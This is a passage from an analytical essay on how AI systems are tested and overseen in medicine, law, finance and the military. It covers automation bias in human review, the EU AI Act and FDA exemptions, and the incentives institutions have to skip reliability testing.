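A step can also receive input that it can't handle. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described such a case in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In earlier tests, Google's software had detected the eye disease about as well as specialists. But nurses in Thai clinics often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the software rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months. Tests on good photographs could not have predicted these rejections.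 Rejecting a poor image was safer than guessing, but some patients then had to travel to see a specialist.

Handovers between people and software can lose even more. In the British experiment with medical chatbots, people who consulted the models named a relevant condition far less often than the models did when given the full description.

### The steps that are hard to score

Testers tend to start with whatever has a clear right answer, such as whether a legal citation refers to a real case, and often leave out whether the case supports the claim. The untested step may matter most. Suppose processing a benefits claim involves three steps handled by suppliers, each correct 99% of the time, and an official's judgement, correct 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole process is correct 78% of the time. Cutting the errors in the suppliers' steps by nine tenths would raise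 that only to 80%.

Breast screening is an example from before the current wave of AI. From 1998, American radiologists could use computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and the radiologist decides which matter. The marking is easy to test on stored scans with known cancers. By 2008, clinics used such software for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

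Constance Lehman and colleagues tested software and radiologists together in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), comparing more than 600,000 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with or without the software. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and false alarms were about equally common. Because the study wasn't randomised, it is weak evidence that the software did harm, but it is good evidence that the software's marks didn't bring the large improvement in diagnosis that people expected.

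Research on AI at work also concentrates on individual tasks and workers. In *LAIbor Economics*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2026) considers whether adopting AI requires changes to the whole organisation and writes that "we know almost nothing about this so far".

### When preparation settles the outcome

A tool that only prepares a decision can still settle it by controlling what the decision-maker sees. Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications and uses software to shortlist 50 of them. If the software drops four of the ten best applicants, the recruiter can't hire any of those four, however carefully they read the shortlist. The employer may never find out, because the people it hires from the shortlist may do well. Similarly, a lender may never find out that some applicants it turned away would have repaid their loans.

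In the benefits office, the summary can have this effect if it leaves out the one report that describes the claimant's worst days. The official may then decide the claim wrongly, even though the decision is reasonable given the summary. A fact-checker who compared every sentence in the summary with the file would find nothing false.

Institutions can test such a tool properly by measuring the final outcome, as Sweden's MASAI trial did for breast screening. The researchers counted the cancers that the whole process found, so their result includes the effect of scans that the AI did not send to a second reader.

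### The European exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used to select job applicants, assess credit, examine asylum claims or assist judges. Suppliers must make these systems suitably accurate and robust, and tell buyers how accurate they are.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or performs a task that only prepares for the assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The Act's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, describes the possible impact of a preparatory task as "very low" and gives examples that include searching files and translating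 initial documents.

A translation can determine the outcome of a case. In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), Andrew Deck of the news site Rest of World described a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim an American court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people because a translation program had changed "I" to "we".

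In the EU, a program that only translates documents for asylum officials could probably qualify for the exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Its supplier would still have to document why it considers the system low-risk, register it in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. But the high-risk rules wouldn't require it to measure how often the program gets pronouns, dates or negatives wrong in Pashto. A more useful test would give officials a human translation of the same statements and count how many decisions change. The exemption makes it less likely that anyone will run that test.

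The exemption has a sensible purpose, because without it an office might need the full high-risk paperwork for a tool that finds duplicate forms. Human translators make mistakes too, and an applicant may prefer a fast translation to a year's wait. But the exemption depends largely on the kind of task, which is a weakness because the same kind of task can be trivial in one case and decisive in another.

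The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close part of this gap. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, suppliers could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into modules. Regulators would assess the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. Software that labels information as "useful" or "less useful" for an assessment would not count as procedural, and having a person make the final decision would not by itself exempt a system from the rules.

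Under the same approach, a module can be exempt on its own but high-risk when combined with others, as in one of the European Commission's examples about courts. An institution that assembles its own system takes on the supplier's duties if it changes an exempt tool's intended purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk. A benefits office that bought a transcriber, a fact extractor and a summariser in different years might do this without noticing. The guidelines would not be binding in any case, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act (DLA Piper, 2026).

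The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU said technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which is a fair reason, since suppliers would have had to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out. But a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cut-off can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rewards suppliers for launching early and may discourage them from replacing an old model with a better one.

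### The American exemption for decision support

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from medical device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the law's four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images or signals. Another, quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), requires that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

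The FDA widened the exemption in practice in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one option. Under the new guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still technically counts as a device, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically plausible and the software meets the other criteria (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). Unusually, the agency made these changes without asking for public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). A day later it also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

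A program might read a patient's record and recommend an antibiotic for a routine infection. It uses ordinary clinical information and shows the doctor the guideline and the recorded penicillin allergy behind its advice, so it could well qualify. The doctor can see that the advice follows from the record, but if the allergy entry is wrong, the displayed reasoning will still look sound. The wrong entry may even make only one option seem plausible, so the doctor might not see the better drug at all.

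Exempt software doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices before or after sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The supplier doesn't have to show the FDA how often the recommendations are right, or report malfunctions as a device maker must. Researchers can use the FDA's records to trace recalls of AI devices, but not faults in exempt software. A hospital can still run its own tests, and a careful supplier will have run some, but a buyer can't count on finding a public record of tests or faults.

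The exemption is easy to defend for software that works like a medical textbook, because the FDA has limited staff and reviewing every digital version of a treatment guideline would delay useful products. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes that software is still likely to face oversight if it gives time-critical instructions or does not show its logic. Requiring software to show the basis for a recommendation also protects against errors in reasoning. It protects much less against missing or outdated information, because the doctor sees only the facts that the software used.

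### When splitting makes a system more reliable

Splitting a task can also expose errors that are hard to find in the final result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each maths problem and used a second model to choose the best. The second model chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems when it was trained on whether each step was right, compared with 72% when it was trained only on final answers. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that checking each step can catch mistakes that checking only the answer misses.

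Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Even a model that made one error in 10,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. The team asked a small model for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

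The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every move has one right answer, the researchers gave the model a rule for finding it, and the position of the discs provides all the information needed for the next step. Voting also works only when errors vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

Parts of the benefits office's work come close to these conditions. A clerk can compare a transcript with the recording, or an extracted date with the medical report. To check the summary, the office could take a random sample of 200 claims and have a second official decide each one from the full file. Two people often disagree even when they read the same papers, so if the two officials disagree on 30 claims, the AI didn't necessarily cause 30 errors. The office would therefore also need a third official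 to decide the same claims from the full file. If the second and third officials disagree on only 10, the preparation is probably changing decisions, and staff can go back through the steps to find out where.

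## Does human review make up for unreliable AI?

Human review catches some of an AI system's errors, but often too few to make up for the system's unreliability. In experiments, people who use AI tend to do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Radiologists and other doctors have followed wrong AI suggestions even in their own field. Review has worked well in breast screening, where researchers tested radiologists and software together on more than 100,000 women.

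### How many errors get through

The residual error rate after human review is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewer misses. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, the residual rate is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%.

The share that a reviewer catches can fall as the work speeds up. Early press reporting on Maven said that an officer could approve 30 targets an hour without the system and 80 with it, which cuts the time for each target from 120 seconds to 45. The other numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 5% of the proposed targets are wrong at either pace, and that the officer catches 60% of the errors at the slower pace but only 30% at the faster one. The number of wrong targets approved each hour is then

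30 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.6 at the slower pace, and

80 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 2.8 at the faster pace.

Even if the officer still caught 60% of the errors, 1.6 an hour would get through. To keep the number at 0.6, the officer would have to catch 85% of them in little more than a third of the time.

A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The review found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of a system cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%, but its reviewers become less careful and miss 80% of the errors instead of 40%. The rate of uncaught errors then falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

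The formula leaves out the correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns. If 100 outputs contain five errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors removes three. But if the reviewer also overturns three of the 95 correct outputs, the process is no more accurate than the AI alone.

People have died both because operators rejected correct automated output and because they trusted faulty output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls the signals ambiguous but also blames the crew's reading of them under stress. In 2003, errors by the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz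 and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, write that the operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results apply directly to human review.

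The team measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

Review worked best when the people were better than the AI. In those experiments the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person left the result 0.54 below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which another team used the same design, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

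| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is awkward for institutions that adopt AI because it outperforms their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its errors. A reviewer may still be worth having, since someone who introduces many small mistakes can also prevent a few disasters, which may not be apparent from an average.

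Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two. Results varied widely, but combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually appear long after the models they test.

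Doctors can have access to a capable model and still gain little from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

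### Wrong suggestions in medicine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

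| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The comparison isn't with radiologists working alone, so part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping them. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than with a real screening system, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they follow it at work.

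Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the ratings of very experienced readers didn't change.

Reviewers can also trust the AI too much when it gives no warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI, while researchers tracked their eye movements. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study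 was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But its result is a problem for any institution that asks staff to review only what the software flags, because nobody looks for what it missed.

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six written cases. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the model's advice contained serious errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

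In a further experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's opinion might therefore be misled in much the same way.

### Automation bias in security decisions

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

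People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after getting its advice. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was often right.

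Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier trials, participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In just those easier trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

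This is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. In practice rounds, the public got 52% right on a two-choice question, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%, and people who can't do a task have little basis for rejecting advice about it. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

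Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That would be a serious problem, but the figure is probably too high. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those trials did not reject the advice.

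The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Good reviewers can therefore use test results, but only if the institution provides them.

### Loss of skill

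Reviewers may become worse at spotting errors as they get used to AI. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who use colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. Their hospitals had begun to use software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months afterwards.

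The study covered 1,443 procedures, and a drop of six points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers didn't assign procedures at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

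Doctors find more growths during colonoscopies while the software is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* found a similar gain at four Danish centres. A hospital using the software could therefore still find more growths overall even if its doctors lost some skill. But doctors need that skill to notice what the software misses and to work without it when it fails.

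### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these rules can make matters worse. When the public worries that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, officials answer that a person will check it. This reassurance makes the algorithm acceptable to use, even though the person can't reliably find its errors.

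Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case that allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against bad scores. It also upheld the sentence because the judge would have given the same one without COMPAS. Green writes that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if scores may change sentences, the court should have examined whether COMPAS was good enough.

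Rules requiring human review can also shift blame to the reviewer. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made a mistake, but the chief and the suppliers had provided a very unreliable tool.

Green is too pessimistic about what reviewers can do. Green's own paper cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Adding AI may also improve officials' decisions, since people with AI usually do better than people alone. That is a reason to test the combination, but a reviewer's presence doesn't prove that a tool is safe.

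Under Green's alternative, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it, and get public approval. This would delay useful tools as well as bad ones. The demand for evidence is the stronger half of the proposal, because an agency can often gather this evidence by running a small experiment with its own staff.

### Why review worked in breast screening

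Sweden's MASAI trial found more cancers than ordinary double reading with 44% less reading work, or about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200. AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

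The danger was that radiologists would relax when they saw a low AI score and miss cancers that a second reader would have found. Missed cancers would tend to appear before the next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. The uncertainty range for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, with the upper end just below the trial's limit of 1.20 for calling AI no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

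The trial is much better evidence about human review than the experiments with planted errors, because it used real patients and a real system with its natural error rate. But it covers only one system in one country, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught, although the final result matters more than that number to a hospital using the same arrangement.

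It probably helped that at least one radiologist read every scan and that the software marked specific spots the radiologist could check by looking. By contrast, a doctor who gets a fluent diagnosis from a language model may have to redo the whole diagnosis to check it.

### Deciding first and using uncertainty

One way to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this helped. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further and kept the AI's results from the radiologists entirely. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI gave a high enough risk score, the scan went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This combination did better than conventional reading.

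But deciding first takes time. An officer who identified every target independently before seeing Maven's answer would lose most of the speed Maven provides. The design is therefore better suited to institutions that want AI to find extra errors than to those that want it to save work.

Another approach is to show reviewers how sure the AI is, for example by displaying the probability of each output, as Dratsch has suggested (RSNA). But in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, people did gain more from AI that explained its answers, though the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

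An institution may do better to use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases get the most attention. Kreps proposes that militaries act immediately on high-confidence identifications, have people review medium-confidence ones, and collect more information on the rest. In the hypothetical Maven example, the officer has an average of 45 seconds per target. Suppose the system flags the least certain fifth of its targets, and the officer spends 180 seconds on each of these and about 11 on each of the others. If the officer catches 70% of the errors among the flagged targets and 10% elsewhere, the result depends on how well the flags pick out errors:

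- If 80% of the errors are among the flagged targets, the officer catches 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58% of them. That is almost as many as at the slower pace.
- If the flags are no better than chance, only 20% of the errors are among the flagged targets. The officer catches 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%, which is worse than giving every target 45 seconds.

An institution would therefore need to test on its own cases how well the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before it lets confident outputs through with little or no review. Kreps proposes this lighter review for some targets.

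### When review closes the gap

Reviewers need enough time to check each output, and the institution has to protect that time as the volume of work grows. If AI triples the number of cases to review, the institution may need more reviewers or have to accept a smaller gain in speed. Review also helps only if someone does it, and lawyers have filed invented citations that they could have caught by looking up the cases.

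Human reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. Without it, they can't notice an outdated database entry or a fact missing from an AI summary. They need skill too, which is why experts quoted by The Decoder want doctors to practise regularly without AI.

Reviewers need to be able to reject an AI's advice in practice as well as under the rules. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm, but if accepting its advice takes one click, busy employees have a reason to agree. Sánchez supports a recommendation that doctors record their reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. Both choices would then take the same effort, but the extra records would use up some of the time that AI is meant to save.

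Finally, reviewers need to learn which errors they missed. When outcomes come late or never, the institution can plant errors with known answers among the real cases, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 120 of 200 planted errors, they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take seven percentage points. The planted errors must resemble the system's real ones, and someone must remove any that reviewers miss before they do harm. The institution can then calculate the residual error rate for its own staff working at their usual pace, and repeat the test when the software or workload changes.

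## Why does the gap differ between domains?

The gap between use and testing depends largely on who is harmed by an AI system's errors and how soon anyone finds out about them. A bank loses its own money when a fraud model fails, so it has a good reason to test the model first. When a targeting system fails, the victims are mostly foreign civilians, and the mistake may stay secret. Similar incentives can also lead people to refuse accurate AI if they would be blamed for its errors but get little of the benefit.

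| Domain | Most consequential common use | Best independent evidence of reliability | Who suffers from errors | When errors come to light | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militaries | Proposing targets for strikes | Press figures from 2024, no recent public test | Civilians, sometimes soldiers | Months or years later, or never | Commanders, ministers, legislatures |
| Courts | Risk scores for bail and sentencing | Studies of past cases, with scores right about two thirds of the time | Defendants, victims of crime | Within months for a mistaken release, never for a needless detention | Judges, legislatures |
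| Hospitals | Sepsis alerts, reading scans | Randomised trials of a few products, studies of patient records for others | Patients | Hours to years | Doctors, managers, and regulators for devices |
| Finance | Fraud and credit decisions | Validators inside banks, who compare predictions with outcomes | Customers and the bank | Weeks for fraud, a year or two for bad loans, rarely for good borrowers refused | Managers, regulators |

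### Why adoption rates don't compare

The table leaves out adoption rates because surveys count different things. The Pentagon counts users, Britain's financial regulators count firms, and American researchers count hospitals.

Figures for AI in American health care alone range from 2% to 81%. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) describes an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of doctors used AI. The trade site DOTmed cites a 2025 survey in which about 52% of health organisations said they actively used AI tools, and another report in which about 2% described their tools as advanced. Qventus' *The AI pilot to payoff gap is widening* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI to hospitals, found that 4% of health systems had scaled up AI with measurable outcomes.

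All four figures can be right because they measure different things. If most of a hospital's doctors used a chatbot on their own phones, a survey of doctors would show heavy use even though the hospital had adopted nothing. Comparing the domains on a common scale would require knowing the share of important decisions that AI influences in each. No domain seems to publish that share, and it would still give a blocked card payment the same weight as an air strike.

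### A rule for when adoption pays

Suppose an institution uses an AI tool on many cases. Let B be the benefit per case, p the probability of an error, L the loss that an error causes, and s the share of that loss that the institution bears. The institution gains from the tool if

B > s × p × L.

Society bears the entire loss, so for society s is 1. If B is $50 and L is $10,000, society should accept an error rate of up to 50/10,000, or 0.5%. An institution that bears a tenth of the loss gains at any error rate below 5%. At an error rate of 3%, it makes an average of $20 per case, while other people lose an average of $270.

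The rule also shows why an institution might skip a test. Suppose nobody knows whether a tool's error rate is 0.2% or 3%. Society would benefit from finding out, because it gains $30 a case at the lower rate and loses $250 at the higher one. But an institution that bears only a tenth of the loss from errors gains $48 a case at the lower rate and $20 at the higher one. It would adopt the tool whatever the test found, so it has no financial reason to pay for even a cheap test.

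The error rate here means errors beyond those people already make. If the AI makes fewer errors than the staff it replaces, and its errors are no more serious, adoption makes sense for everyone.

The institution may also get only a share b of the benefit, in which case it gains when b × B > s × p × L. An institution that gets a tenth of the benefit but bears the whole loss will accept an error rate of at most 0.05%, so it will refuse many tools that society would want it to use.

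### How liability, secrecy and delay change the share

The adopter's share of the loss, s, is roughly the probability that an error is traced to the adopter, multiplied by the fraction of the loss it then has to bear. If a fifth of errors are traced to the institution and it bears half the loss from each, s is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

Liability makes an institution bear more of the harm its errors cause. The share it bears can differ between errors by the same system. A bank that lends to someone who defaults loses the money it lent. If it refuses a good borrower, it loses only some profit, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house.

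Secrecy lowers the probability that anyone traces an error. If classification reduces that probability from one in five to one in fifty, s falls to 0.01, and the institution in the example above would gain at any error rate below 50%.

When a system's errors take years to discover, the manager who chose it may have left before the institution bears the consequences. If managers have a 20% chance of leaving each year, only about a third will still be there after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A manager who expects errors to emerge that late has less reason to pay for a test now.

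The rule is a simplification. Doctors and soldiers care about the people they harm even if nobody will sue or punish them, which in effect raises s. The rule also leaves out habit and assumes that institutions have some idea of the error rate.

### Sullivan's case that military AI is abnormal

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that AI will spread slowly through safety-critical work, but treats the military as an exception. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, attributes this exception to rivalry, externalised costs and secrecy.

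When a military doesn't know whether an AI tool works, rivalry gives it a reason to hurry. If it plans for the worst case, it has to assume that the tool works and that the enemy will get it first. A civilian firm with the same uncertainty can wait. In its strategy, the Pentagon followed this reasoning and ordered quick adoption of AI. Sullivan argues that nothing in the private sector is comparable, because firms there mostly choose their own pace.

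Taxpayers pay for military projects that fail. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, instead of choosing one supplier. Failures do much worse harm to people in war zones. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme lets foreign arms companies try their products in battle and get data on how they perform, but Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if a product fails.

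Secrecy hides many military failures. Outsiders can't examine classified systems, and courts often defer to the government on national security. Even the military may not know whom it hit. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, so people were making many such errors before the current AI systems existed.

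Sullivan identifies a risk that the cost-share rule omits because the rule covers only errors. Israel's AI tools reportedly raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. The law of war requires militaries to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage separately for each strike, so many more strikes could kill many more civilians even if every target were lawful and correctly identified.

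Of the argument's three parts, externalised costs and secrecy explain early adoption without justifying it. Rivalry might justify it, because the whole country suffers if it loses a war. In the cost-share rule, rivalry raises the benefit, B. If B rose from $50 to $500, society too should accept an error rate of 5%. Some of that benefit disappears once the enemy adopts the same technology, though a country that did not adopt it could still be worse off.

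Militaries also suffer the consequences of some of their own errors. If a drone misses, the soldiers who launched it may be killed. The argument therefore applies better to target lists drawn up far from the fighting than to weapons whose failures endanger their users.

### Courts and civilian agencies as a test

Courts should be a good contrast to the military, since lawyers have an opponent who gains by exposing their mistakes. Sullivan writes that the judge notices when a chatbot invents citations, and judges and opponents have caught many such filings. But lawyers had started using the tools anyway, so the risk of exposure seems to lead to penalties for errors after adoption more than it delays adoption.

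When courts use risk scores, mistaken releases are easier to see than needless detentions. The local news may report a serious crime by someone a judge released, but nobody will ever know that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Stevenson and Doleac's *Roadblock to Reform* notes that 29 American states elect their trial judges, who therefore have a strong reason to avoid looking soft on crime. These judges bear a large share of the consequences when they release someone by mistake, and almost none when they detain someone needlessly.

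An algorithm can reduce the blame a judge bears when a release goes wrong, because the judge can point to its recommendation. The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions between 2011 and 2013, when the risk predictions that judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed. The recommendations affected judges' decisions independently of the predictions. Judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so a plausible explanation is that a recommendation of leniency protected their reputations.

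Sullivan's argument is harder to defend for civilian agencies. Sullivan writes that no government seems eager to let comparable AI distribute civil benefits. This may be true of full automation by the latest models, but agencies have let worse software make such decisions. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided by itself and found that 93% involved no fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

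That software was not AI, but the people it accused bore most of the harm for years. Shifting the harm onto others can therefore be enough for an institution to rely on a system that doesn't work, even without a military rival or military secrecy. Most American hospitals now use AI scribes and predictive models, so Sullivan's description of health care as a field where cautious practitioners obstruct adoption is also too simple. The military differs from other fields more in how many lives depend on its AI and how little evidence outsiders can see than in how fast it adopts AI.

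### Public defenders and an accurate predictor

People sometimes don't use a tool even when it tests well. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted a client's sentence, which could help them advise the client on whether to accept a plea bargain. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. Yet they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing.

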